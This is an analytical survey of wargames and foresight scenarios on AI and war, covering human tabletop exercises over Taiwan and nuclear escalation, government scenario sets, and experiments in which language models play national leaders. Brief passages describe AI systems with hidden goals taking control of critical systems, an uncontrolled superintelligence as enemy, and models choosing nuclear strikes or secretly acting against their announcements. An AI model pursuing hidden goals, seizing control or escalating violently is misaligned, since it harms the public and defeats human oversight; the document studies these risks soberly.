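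The side that had fallen behind attacked because it expected the winner's AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage. The facilitators think a treaty guaranteeing each side's autonomy could ease that fear, but it would face the commitment problem. Even when the leading team had made its system as safe as it could, its rival often went to war to stop the leader's values from becoming permanent. In other games a state attacked because the leading companies were neglecting safety. This was more typical of China when two American companies were racing each other.

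War never improved the outcome of a game. It killed researchers, destroyed data centres and safety work, and gave the survivors a reason to deploy AI in a hurry. Seizing Taiwan's chip factories slowed Western companies but did not stop the race, and sometimes helped China if China could restart production. None of the four standard teams plays Taiwan, so nobody had the job of defending the island, sabotaging the factories or inflicting losses on the invaders. The invasion rate of one in three games is therefore a poor guide to how likely an invasion really is. Rubel's warning about games that end on schedule also applies to attacks in the last round.

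The facilitators say that running the game made them much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI. They helped write the rules and judged the moves, so their worry is not independent evidence that such a war is likely. The chain of motives is better supported because many different groups of players arrived at it, though the facilitators shaped it each time. They acknowledge this influence, along with their similar ages, gender and academic affiliations, and call for other teams to build their own games. The AI Futures Project, among others, has since run such exercises.

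### Newer versions

By March 2025 players could represent OpenAI or the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The game had followed giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft while smaller firms produced much of the most innovative AI, a flaw acknowledged in the study that the new roles partly fix. Games still took four to five hours, and attempts at a much shorter version had failed. At a participant's request, the team had also added a mechanism that models compute separately.

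Gruetzemacher told Axios that the race is very sensitive to changes of power in Washington, and that he wanted to bring the game to members of the Trump administration. In the 43 games, a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually broke agreements and tended to end badly. But the study found that even American players were poor at switching quickly between playing presidents of different parties, so this result may reflect how players imagined Republicans.

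Technology Strategy Roleplay, a British charity, now owns the game and also develops other exercises, including *Science 2030*, a simulation of the next five years of AI in scientific research. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* announces a session on *Science 2030* with Google DeepMind and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. CSER describes surveys of *Intelligence Rising* players before and after each exercise, which could show whether the game changes what people believe about AI. So far, the facilitators have judged this only from conversations during and after play.

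## Wargames with autonomous weapons, 2020–2026

*Intelligence Rising* treats military strength as a score, and its rules do not cover what AI does on a battlefield. Defence think tanks have run games about battlefield AI, in which no side is close to superintelligence. AI steers drones and submarines, fires missile defences or advises commanders, and the war is usually between the United States and China over Taiwan or nearby islands.

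Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human instructions. Military writers say a person is "in the loop" if the weapon needs their approval to attack, "on the loop" if they can intervene, and "out of the loop" if they can do neither. A drone that a pilot steers by radio is uncrewed but not autonomous, so a wargame can include many drones but very little AI.

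### RAND's blockade by one destroyer

RAND, an American research organisation, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* in 2020. Its lead author, Yuna Huh Wong, describes the report's central wargame in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). In the game, China dominates East Asia while the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it, and all four have AI and autonomous weapons. Wong's team wanted to know whether a conflict could escalate at machine speed if machines made the decisions.

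The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, gives the moves in order:

- China announces that it will impose its will on the region. The United States uses a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the central AI system that advises Chinese commanders. The carrier is so little modernised that this hardly harms it.
- The United States and Japan hold exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China only watches.
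- China's AI sends one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans see no point in the move, and the blockade fails.
- China begins unrestricted submarine warfare and uses AI and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port. An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship goes down.
- The allies send out submarine hunters, and China shoots down the uncrewed ones. The allies then sink a Chinese submarine with its crew aboard.
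- China fires a full-scale missile salvo at the allied fleets near the Senkakus. They take casualties and withdraw out of range, and China declares victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers next, but the game stopped there.

Wong's team had speculated that robots might destroy one another without anybody caring. She recalls that the wargame became "a different game" after the first human deaths.

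RAND explains the escalation by who made the decisions and who was exposed to fire. The United States and Japan kept humans in charge and sent machines forward, while China let AI decide and put its sailors within range. RAND considers the American and Japanese arrangement less likely to cause escalation, because a person can hesitate and losing a drone creates less pressure to retaliate. But that arrangement left the initiative with China, which largely decided when to escalate.

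RAND also concludes that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The sequence of moves better supports a different explanation. The Americans could not tell what a one-ship blockade meant, China could sink a cargo ship and shoot down aircraft without killing anyone, and people, not machines, lost patience and sank the submarine. None of these steps had to happen in seconds. A game in which human players talk and take turns also cannot show much about speed. RAND calls the report exploratory.

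### How machine speed could widen a war

The case for worrying about speed therefore rests more on theory than on the game. Burgess Laird, one of Wong's co-authors, sets it out for a crisis between the United States and Russia in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). He describes four dangers:

- A state facing weapons that strike at machine speed fears losing its forces before it can react, so it is tempted to strike first.
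- The fighting outruns politics. Leaders have no time to exchange messages or look for a way out.
- An attack on ordinary forces looks like an attack on nuclear ones. In Laird's example, set around 2030, NATO drone swarms suppress air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad to help expel a Russian invasion force. Russia's nuclear forces rely on the same networks, so Moscow might use nuclear weapons while it still can.
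- Machines misread restraint. An enemy may slow its attacks to make room for talks, but a weapon programmed to exploit every opening could treat the lull as a chance to attack harder.

Misreading restraint would be dangerous even in a slow war. It also comes closest to what went wrong in the RAND game, although in that game humans misread a machine.

Autonomous weapons might also make a crisis more stable. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) describes a hypothetical naval blockade by autonomous weapons that attack anything coming within a set distance. If they do so reliably and the other side knows it, they act as a tripwire, because no commander can lose their nerve and hold fire. If the weapons are unreliable or the warning is unclear, the approaching side has to guess whether they will attack. Both conditions are hard to meet while the two countries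 keep these weapons secret. In RAND's wargame, players used autonomy settings to signal resolve. China left the fully autonomous missile defences alone, as the tripwire idea predicts, but then put pressure on Japan's ports.

Governments may refuse to delegate this much. According to an analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center, American leaders facing a blockade of Taiwan would probably limit autonomous weapons to tasks such as gathering intelligence or laying smart mines, because they would fear escalation and could not see how the AI reached its decisions. According to the same analysis, better defences against semi-autonomous drones make full autonomy more urgent, so this restraint could weaken in a long war.

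The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the Hoover Institution used a tabletop exercise to examine safety rules for autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes a South China Sea crisis set six years ahead, in which an American carrier group supports the Philippines and the United States and China both deploy large uncrewed fleets. Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander who convened the exercise, offered the experts several options, from an American statement of norms to extensive talks with China. They concluded that the United States should adopt safety rules even if China refused or cheated, because American machines would at least not add to the confusion. Such rules would help to prevent collisions but would do little to reassure a government that fears a disarming attack.

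### An experiment with 29 officials and experts

In *Algorithmic Stability* (2024), Benjamin Jensen and two colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) object that fears about escalation had gone untested, resting on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative wargames. They ran their own exercise as an experiment in early 2023. Their 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security.

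The countries were fictional so that opinions about China would not affect the results. Players advised Green State, whose ally Orange State has a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both have nuclear weapons. Each side's military relies on a "battle network" of sensors, data processing, communications, decision-making and weapons, with AI helping throughout. Players were randomly assigned to two groups, whose briefings differed only in whether they included intelligence on how far Purple had built AI into its network.

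Purple followed a script, so every group faced the same escalation. After an opening dispute, Purple fired cruise missiles at Orange's bases and killed four Green advisers. In the last round, it struck Green's satellites, early-warning radars and bomber airfields and threatened to use nuclear weapons. Players chose responses from menus, said which layer of Purple's network to hit and rated the nuclear risk.

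The two groups mostly behaved alike. In the opening round, over 60 percent of players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and sanctions, and nobody relied on force alone. The groups showed no statistically significant difference in how hard they pushed, what they targeted or how much nuclear risk they saw. But in the last round, players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes, while the others hit harder with conventional weapons, which they described as escalating to de-escalate.

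Jensen and colleagues' experiment cannot support their conclusions that AI does not make crises more dangerous on its own and that officials should stop worrying about Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the experiment measured only the effect of *knowing about* the AI. Each group had about fifteen players, so if a quarter of one group chose an option, about three quarters of the other would have to choose it for a standard test to reliably detect the difference. Purple also followed a script, so the experiment could not produce the danger Laird describes, in which the two sides' machines drive each other to escalate.

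The one positive result is also fragile. The study reports about six tests, and six independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce at least one false alarm about a quarter of the time. The result is still plausible because it fits the players' explanation that they struck harder to make up for what they did not know. Jensen and colleagues ask for more players, more non-Americans and a version in which the rival has no AI. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency and the Carnegie Corporation paid for the work.

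### When autonomy mainly changes the losses

In most wargames about Taiwan, uncrewed weapons matter because they are expendable. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023), the usual point of comparison, included little AI. It describes a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that was played 24 times at CSIS. In most runs the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion, but with heavy losses. The organisers varied whether Japan fought from the start, whether the Philippines allowed American bases and whether moderators permitted strikes on mainland China, according to Military Times' *In think tank’s Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost*. In nearly all runs, ground forces on the island reached a stalemate within about three weeks of simulated fighting.

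Drone advocates hope to win a war over Taiwan more cheaply. RAND has run Taiwan games, some of them with the US Air Force, and The War Zone's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames* describes a 2020 Air Force game with an imagined swarm of small drones. In a RAND report from the same year, hundreds of cheap, networked drones guide American missiles towards the invasion fleet. In such a war, autonomy helps find targets, while political leaders still decide whether to fight and when to stop.

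RAND's *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020) did model autonomy closely. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues rewrote the rules and combat statistics of a commercial board game for remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles. This makes the assumptions visible, but the battles were between companies of soldiers, far below the level at which a war escalates.

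In CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), Stacie Pettyjohn, Hannah Dennis and Molly Campbell combined a tabletop exercise on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan with studies of the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. They used the exercise to develop ways for each side to fight with drones, not to determine a winner. They found that China was then better placed to use drones, and that distance put the United States at a disadvantage because its drones would have to fly much farther than those in Ukraine and would therefore cost more. They expected people to steer most American drones remotely or share control with software. They also recommended autonomous attack drones against ships, but with "relatively simple autonomy". O'Donnell's *How underwater drones could shape a potential Taiwan-China conflict* (2024) gave more prominence to rising autonomy.

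The Mitchell Institute belongs to the Air & Space Forces Association, which supports the US Air Force. According to 19FortyFive, about 60 American, British, Australian and Japanese participants from the armed forces and industry took part in its June 2025 game. Two teams with different air forces faced a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2035. Team Doolittle had the force that current plans would produce. Team Mitchell had the new F-47 fighter, more bombers and more Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are drones meant to fly with crewed fighters. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight* reports that Team Mitchell had fewer fighters overall, but the Mitchell Institute's slides (2026) give the two teams roughly equal totals.

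Both teams had to decide how close to Taiwan to base their aircraft. Chinese missiles destroyed planes on the ground at bases near the island, and the organisers judged that both teams would lose more aircraft to missiles than to air combat. Planes based farther away could fly fewer missions. Both teams split their forces and attacked in pulses. Team Doolittle concentrated on the invasion force, and the organisers ruled that this would fail because China could keep moving up reinforcements. Team Mitchell also struck deep inside China and might have stopped the invasion. Neither team could have kept fighting through a long war.

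The players unanimously preferred Team Mitchell's force, which is unsurprising because the institute acknowledges that such a force needs extra money. A fair test would have given both teams the same budget. Team Mitchell also had better bombers and fighters, so the game cannot isolate what the drones contributed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mitchell wargames* describes an earlier Mitchell game that focused on the drones and found that moderately capable autonomous aircraft would help crewed ones and impose costs on China. The institute's recommendations include shifting money from the Army to the Air Force and Navy. Air & Space Forces Association's *How Big Should the Air Force Be?* (2026) describes a larger game that the institute ran with 80 experts in June 2026, which added a conflict in Europe.

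AI controlled the weapons in *Aquatic Tiger*, an Atlantic Council game held in November 2025 (Garlauskas 2026). Former American officials, scholars and industry experts played the United States and China over two days. The United States had long-range submarine drones, which AI controlled because they could rarely communicate under water. In the scenario, a Chinese aircraft crashed after colliding with a Taiwanese drone, and China responded with a "quarantine" that forced cargo for Taiwan through mainland ports.

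In the second turn a Chinese frigate sank a Taiwanese coast guard ship, and soon the frigate exploded, apparently hit by a torpedo or an underwater drone. The Chinese team assumed the Americans were responsible, declared a full blockade and struck Taiwanese bases. By the third turn China was destroying the drones in the Taiwan Strait faster than replacements could arrive. In the Luzon Strait, to the south, drones attacked in swarms and sank Chinese ships. The war was still growing when the game ended.

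Garlauskas and his co-authors count the drones' unclear origin as an advantage that limits escalation, but in the second turn of their game it had the opposite effect, when China blamed Washington without proof. Here too, the drones escalated the war through a misreading, not through speed. Although this game had the most autonomous weapons, its players never explored who would authorise an autonomous attack, the decision that makes these weapons controversial. US rules restrict such attacks, and a submerged drone may be unable to request permission.

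Heritage's *TIDALWAVE*, which Allen (2026) calls an AI wargame in *AI Wargame Points to Catastrophe for US*, used AI as an analytical tool to simulate a long war with China and find where supplies would run out. This use of AI does not show how AI weapons would change the war.

### Sponsors and single runs

Albacore, a maker of underwater drones, paid for *Aquatic Tiger* and gave technical advice. The Atlantic Council says that it controls its own conclusions and that Albacore's staff had no part in writing the brief. The results partly support this, because *Aquatic Tiger* calls the drones useful but not decisive and rates their value against an invasion as low. It rates their value as "high" only for a campaign against Chinese ports and shipping beyond the Taiwan Strait, an idea that came from discussions after the game and was not played. The brief also asks Congress to follow up on buying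 such drones and to loosen export controls on them, which would benefit any company that makes them.

The control team in *Aquatic Tiger* doubted that a single drone could do much damage to a large ship. The Blue side later judged that this undervalued large numbers of drones acting as a mobile minefield. The game ran only once, so nobody played it with a higher estimate of the drones' value.

Cancian and colleagues repeated their invasion game, and CSIS later ran a game of a Chinese blockade 26 times, according to its report *Lights Out?*. But when the organisers change the assumptions between runs, they run each combination only a few times. The report of the invasion game includes a section on why its results differ from those of classified Pentagon games. Outsiders cannot settle this disagreement because they can read only the unclassified report.

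In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory say that most of the self-described analytic wargames they have reviewed lack adequate statistics or control groups. Like Rubel, they think that games push players towards action. They accept the designers' main excuse, that people are expensive and no budget covers enough sessions to average out differences in their backgrounds and moods. They propose studying language models as players, which are cheap to run hundreds of times but repeat the same bias each time.

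Wong defends the single game on other grounds. She cites Thomas Schelling, the economist and RAND wargamer, who said that people, however intelligent, cannot list the things that have not occurred to them. A game can bring those things up. On that view, RAND's one-destroyer blockade was worth playing even if no real AI would ever order it, because it gave planners a reason to ask, before they buy such systems, what the other side will think the machines are doing.

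## Government and institutional foresight, 2021–2026

A wargame follows one crisis as the players' decisions shape it, while the government offices and think tanks that study possible futures for planners usually write several scenarios side by side without naming any of them as the forecast. Some of their surveys cover the whole world, such as *Global Trends 2040* (2021), by the US National Intelligence Council, and *Global Strategic Trends* (2024), by the UK Ministry of Defence. Others cover only AI, and three of these raise the prospect of war between AI powers: a Canadian exercise of March 2025, a Brussels think tank's scenarios of July 2025 and a British government set of June 2026. *AI 2027*, by contrast, follows one path in detail.

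Planners test a policy against several possible futures because a plan that works in only one is fragile. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* describes scenarios as a way to find a course of action that works under a range of conditions. Avin, a designer of *Intelligence Rising*, argues in a chapter on methods for exploring AI futures that no method reliably predicts what AI will do, but that using several together can reduce surprise.

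### How to build a set of futures

The scenario writers choose the questions that are most important and most uncertain, and give each a few possible answers. They list every combination of answers, discard those that make no sense, and turn some of the rest into stories. Foresight specialists call listing and discarding the combinations morphological analysis.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains how the office built its first set of scenarios in 2023, with help from more than 70 experts. Five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, gave 32 combinations. Checking every outcome against every other cut these to 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

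The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, including whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster and whether the American lead over China is shorter than a year. The questions give 512 combinations of answers. The Centre's staff narrowed these down by looking at two or three answers at a time, then grouped those that remained into about ten stories. After feedback from 20 experts, they finished with five scenarios, each with two endings.

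Any given pair of answers appears in 128 of the 512 combinations, so ruling out one pair can remove a quarter of all the futures. The Centre discarded every future in which the United States and China race each other with state-backed AI projects but AI cannot speed up its own development. It reasoned that governments would not make AI a national security priority unless it could. If arms races in its set always come with very fast AI progress, this rule is the reason. The rule is open to doubt, because the drones in the Taiwan wargames would be worth racing for even if AI never improved itself.

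Unless there is an international agreement, the Centre also rules out any world in which one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else while the American lead over China is under a year. By its definitions, both can be true only if the leading developer is not American. The rule therefore excludes the future in which China is a year ahead and the United States has to decide whether to let it win.

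None of the three sets gives its futures probabilities. The Centre for Future Generations considered doing so but chose to emphasize the decisions that lead to each outcome. The Government Office for Science treats likelihood as outside its scope, and argues that deep uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be calculated. That is too strong, because a rough probability can be useful even when nobody can calculate it exactly. But because the sets lack probabilities, the number of wars in a set does not show how likely war is. According to *The future of AI*, the Centre chose its scenarios partly because they were varied and thought-provoking.

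### The Ottawa workshop

On 26 March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a workshop in Ottawa with the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. In *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe the scenarios they prepared and report participants' comments on them without naming the speakers.

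They combined five possible rates of AI progress up to 2030 with two answers to whether people can control AI and three to how many developers lead the field. They picked five of the resulting 30 combinations, favouring extreme ones because governments tend to neglect them. They left out futures in which AI progress stops at AGI because they expect AGI to lead to superintelligence almost immediately.

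| Future | AI in 2030 | How war between powers could start |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Barely better than in 2026, but widely used | No new cause; the balance between superpowers hardly changes |
| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many tasks, but short of AGI | One side suddenly becomes able to destroy hidden nuclear weapons or launch a catastrophic cyberattack |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligences under human control | Rivals misjudge each other, especially early in the race |
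| Hyperpower | One superintelligence under human control | A rival strikes to stop the leader, or the leader strikes first |
| Rogue ASI (artificial superintelligence) | Superintelligence that nobody controls | The AI itself becomes the enemy |

The danger in Precarious Precipice is that AI able to find hidden missiles weakens nuclear deterrence by giving both sides a reason to fire early. Such a future requires neither superintelligence nor self-improving AI, so the Centre's rule about arms races would tend to exclude it.

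Hypercompetition has two versions. In one, five companies (two in the United States, two in China and one elsewhere) each control a superintelligence. These companies have so much power over their governments that corporate rivalry could escalate from cyberattacks to fighting between armies. In the other, the American and Chinese governments each have one superintelligence, and neither can be sure of winning without terrible damage to itself. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think this could settle into a stable standoff if the AI systems give accurate assessments and advise coexistence, but leaders would have to believe reassuring advice from a machine they do not fully understand. Participants compared the situation with the Cold War and worried that mistaken beliefs about who was ahead could provoke a pre-emptive attack.

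When participants imagined the United States as the only holder of superintelligence, several named nuclear confrontation as "the first and main risk". One thought an adversary might start it to limit American dominance before the gap became too wide. Others suggested that the United States might use its advantage to attack its enemies. Participants also argued that rivals' beliefs matter more than the truth, so a company's false boast would be dangerous. They imagined that the leading country might pretend to destroy its system while secretly working on it.

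In the discussion of a Chinese monopoly, by contrast, nobody named a benefit, and some participants called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Participants listed a third world war and the annexation of Taiwan among the risks but not a pre-emptive American strike, although the United States would have the same motive to strike that they had attributed to its adversaries. Their proposals were mostly diplomatic. Some of the contrast may reflect who was in each breakout group, but some participants said openly that they were judging the United States as Canada's ally.

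In the closing session, one participant said the riskiest futures were those in which the fewest people held superintelligence. In *Intelligence Rising*, by contrast, more developers mean more risk, because the rules treat each one as another chance of an unsafe system. The Ottawa futures with one or more controlled superintelligences assume people can reliably control them, so additional holders can keep one another in check.

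Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider such control highly unrealistic by 2030, but included it because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. Hypercompetition and Hyperpower, the futures that lead most directly to great-power war, therefore rest on a premise that Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt. Precarious Precipice requires less control, so it is more useful for thinking about such a war. The only figure they offer is a hypothetical 5 percent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years, which they say would be enough to oblige governments to prepare.

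Their recommendations include arms-control agreements, limits on AI in key military decisions, and protocols that would make sabotage and retaliation predictable. These protocols would require contact between rivals, and one participant said that mutual assured destruction without talks to create the assurance is "just mutual destruction".

### An arms race with two endings

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, tell the Centre's five stories period by period. Of the ten endings, only Hot War is built around a war between great powers. It belongs to the scenario called Arms Race, which assumes that both governments think AI will decide who dominates the world and that neither can verify what the other is building. It unfolds as follows:

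1. In 2026 the leading American company shows officials a model that finds unknown security flaws by itself. The president starts a secret project with the three top AI companies. China soon discovers it and merges its own companies' efforts under the state.
2. In 2027 Chinese agents steal American model weights with an insider's help. The United States keeps the theft quiet, tightens its controls on chipmaking equipment and prepares a cyberattack. By June China has caught up, but it then falls behind again.
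3. In February 2028 the American cyberattack cuts much of the power to China's main AI site and costs it a month of progress. China attacks power grids near American data centres, but backup generators limit the damage.
4. China's president expects the United States to have superhuman AI before 2029 and fears that it could disable China's nuclear weapons. In July 2028 he offers a joint pause in military AI, linked to China's actions over Taiwan. Washington refuses because it could not verify the pause.

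A month later the story splits. In one branch, Hot War, Chinese troops land on Taiwan, both sides launch cyberattacks, and missiles hit American bases in Japan and the Philippines. Largely automated command systems retaliate within seconds. Drone swarms sink aircraft carriers, and Taiwan's main chip factories burn. As the war turns against China, its president orders strikes on data centres in the United States. The branch ends with the Americans hitting Chinese data centres in return and warning that they will treat another such attack as a nuclear first strike.

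In the other ending, Multipolar World, China blockades the island instead. The United States gives it 72 hours to stop, and China threatens to use nuclear weapons unless the secret American AI work ends. The American president gives way. Both countries pause some military AI programmes, outside auditors move into data centres and chip factories, and the world divides into American, Chinese and European blocs.

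China's motive is again the commitment problem, as it attacks because it expects to be helpless later. Automation makes the fighting faster but does not start this war, since a president chooses the invasion and the strikes on American data centres. The scenario's weak point is that Özcan and colleagues do not explain why China would land troops in one version and send ships in the other. The blockade ending also weakens the American reason for refusing a pause. Washington accepts one in August, although verification is no better than it was in July, because refusing has become more dangerous.

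The Centre for Future Generations added its happier ending only after reviewers argued that the two countries might choose measured moves and a long standoff. It had previously assumed that a state-backed race would lead to acute conflict. The reviewers improved the set of scenarios but also tie it to other works, so agreement among these works is weak evidence. They included Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who wrote the Ottawa futures, and two members of the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*. Two more, Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, co-wrote a paper on possible AI trajectories to 2030 that the OECD published in February 2026.

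The Centre's other stories show what might prevent an AI arms race or restart one. In The Plateau, governments lose interest in racing once they conclude that AI will not give them a decisive military edge. In Unstable Pause, one of the endings of the Diplomacy scenario, the United States and China forbid the release of stronger models but keep developing them in secret. Some American officials believe that further progress could decide a war over Taiwan within two years. In 2031 both governments allow limited use of AI research agents and call this confidence-building, but their generals treat it as a sprint, and the pause becomes a race, though without any fighting.

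### Britain's futures for 2030

The Government Office for Science updated the British scenarios with the AI Security Institute and the technology ministry. The new set uses six uncertainties instead of five. One is global cooperation, scored from 1 to 5. At 1, rivalry over the most powerful and militarised AI drives conflict and disrupts supply chains. Even at 5, where countries agree on shared standards, strategic competition and the militarisation of AI continue.

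War between great powers is not the main subject of any of the five scenarios, although conflict or the threat of it appears in several:

- In Slow Burn, AI is central to military operations, and states frequently launch AI-enabled cyberattacks. Strong AI defences keep these from escalating seriously.
- In Open Frontier, geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and leaves developers short of compute, so AI progress slows after 2028.
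- In Take-Off, the United States controls the best systems and China is close behind. Their arms race pushes safety aside, and AI systems with hidden goals gain control of critical systems.

In Open Frontier, conflict comes first and slows AI, whereas most stories about an AI race ask whether fast progress will lead to war. The Centre made a similar assumption when it estimated developers' compute use in each of its futures. In Hot War, the invasion of Taiwan pushes growth in compute use below its earlier trend. A government that starts a war to avoid losing the race might delay AI progress for everyone, including itself.

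### Why these stories stop before the war

The British and Canadian scenario sets treat war as a risk or a background event, and Hot War ends just as the nuclear danger becomes acute. Their stated purposes partly explain this. The Government Office for Science wants one set that every department can use, from health to defence, and asks policy teams to write more detailed scenarios for their own fields. It also leaves out any action by the British government so that departments can test their own ideas. A detailed war over Taiwan would be hard to write under that rule, because Britain's decision to join or stay out would be part of the plot.

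The British and Canadian futures also mostly describe the state of the world in 2030, rather than the sequence of moves and replies that makes up a war. The Centre's set presents its scenarios as sequences of events, and it is the only one of the three sets to show a war starting.

Official caution may also be part of the reason, since a government that describes a war with a named country risks looking as if it expects one. The British document opens with a disclaimer that it is not a statement of policy. But caution cannot explain everything, because the Canadian report, from a workshop that a government office co-hosted, discusses nuclear strikes, a third world war and the annexation of Taiwan.

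Ending a scenario early is reasonable if the aim is to prevent a war, because the decisions that could prevent it come first. It helps less with later decisions. Hot War ends with a threat to answer the next strike on an American data centre as if it were a nuclear attack. A planner would need to know whether China believes the threat and who could still halt automated retaliation. In RAND's crisis exercises, people playing national leaders face questions of this kind.

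## Wargames in which language models decide, 2024–2026

People made nearly all the decisions in the games described so far. Some researchers now give the decisions to language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which produces text in response to written instructions called a prompt. They do this partly to learn how such a model would behave if a government relied on its advice. Some, including League and Dawson, also hope that models can stand in for human players. Results differ on whether models are more warlike than humans or less.

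### Eight countries run by one model

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, simulated eight fictional countries, loosely modelled on real ones, over 14 one-day turns. In each run, one language model decided for all eight. Each turn, every country could send messages and take up to three of 27 possible actions, ranging from trade deals to nuclear attack. A separate model then described the consequences. The team tested five models in three starting scenarios (no incident, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

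All the models tended to build up their countries' armed forces, even without provocation. With the peaceful opening, GPT-4 never attacked anyone. GPT-3.5 chose a nuclear action only 0.2 percent of the time, but with eight countries acting for 14 turns, that averaged 1.2 per simulation. GPT-4-Base, which had not had the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, chose nuclear actions about 7 percent of the time, once explaining a strike with "We have it! Let's use it."

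The scores can mislead about which model is more dangerous, because models that took more actions tended to score higher. Each action earned points for severity, from −2 for de-escalation through 4 for military posturing to 60 for a nuclear attack, and a country's score was the sum. With the peaceful opening, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 without a single violent act, while Meta's Llama-2-Chat averaged 4.4 despite choosing both violent and nuclear actions. GPT-4 scored higher because it took about three times as many actions.

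### Models compared with 214 experts

Rivera's experiment had no human players. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave the same game to models and to 214 national security experts in 48 teams. An earlier version of the paper covers only 107 experts in 21 teams, so two sets of figures are in circulation.

The teams advise the American president in 2026, when a carrier group near the Taiwan Strait faces a mass of small Chinese militia boats. In the first move, they recommend when to open fire and whether to use a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training. Before the second move, the president uses the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and a misfire causes Chinese casualties. The teams must then respond to China, which is randomly assigned to seek either escalation or the status quo.

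GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played 80 games, in which the model wrote out a discussion among six team members and then chose from 21 actions across two moves. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the experts did, with no statistically significant difference. The newer models matched the experts on fewer actions, GPT-4 on ten and GPT-4o on nine. The comparison could have missed small differences even on these actions, because it included only 48 teams.

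The models were more cautious than the experts in some ways. In the first move, all three models more often preferred to hold fire unless fired upon, though GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon pick targets. Without a simulated discussion, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made less aggressive choices than the experts. Longer discussions led to more aggressive choices, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts and made GPT-4o more aggressive than them.

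Adding a list of the president's priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels, even though the last priority was to avoid escalating the crisis. This was perhaps because protecting American lives came first. Describing every team member as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change any model's choices. The simulated members also hardly ever disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony".

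### A cautious AI council

*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a wargame in which a council played entirely by GPT-4 was more peaceful than a council of human players. The National Security Institute at George Mason University in Virginia ran the game once, in December 2023. It adapted the scenario from one by the Hoover Institution's wargaming programme, where two of Lamparth's co-authors work. A breakdown disables an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait, and Chinese forces keep other ships in its group from helping. The two councils handled the crisis separately, against the same Chinese team.

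The humans threatened force, launched cyberattacks, imposed wide sanctions and escorted merchant ships through the strait. GPT-4 proposed high-level talks and tried to limit the confrontation. The humans called China's attack on an American satellite an act of war, while GPT-4 looked into legal action. China backed down when it faced the humans, but when it faced GPT-4 it attacked Kinmen and Matsu, two Taiwanese island groups near the Chinese coast, to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan.

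Jaffer and Jones think GPT-4's caution encouraged China to attack. One game cannot establish that, especially since the Chinese players were American staff of the institute and were not fully separated from the human council's meetings. The human council had also decided not to use force to defend Kinmen and Matsu, so China might have taken the islands whichever opponent it faced.

GPT-4 was more useful as an adviser. It proposed evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and a campaign against Chinese propaganda, none of which the human council had considered. The human players said afterwards that they would often have adopted such ideas if an assistant had suggested them. But GPT-4 also ignored some of the organisers' questions.

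### Nuclear crises between models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, a King's College London study, Payne (2026) reports far more violence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Every turn, both sides assess the situation, predict the opponent's move and announce an intention. At the same time they secretly choose an action, which need not match the announcement. The 30 options run from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models see a description of each option but not its rank on this scale. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaces a chosen action with a more violent one, and the opponent cannot tell that this was an accident.

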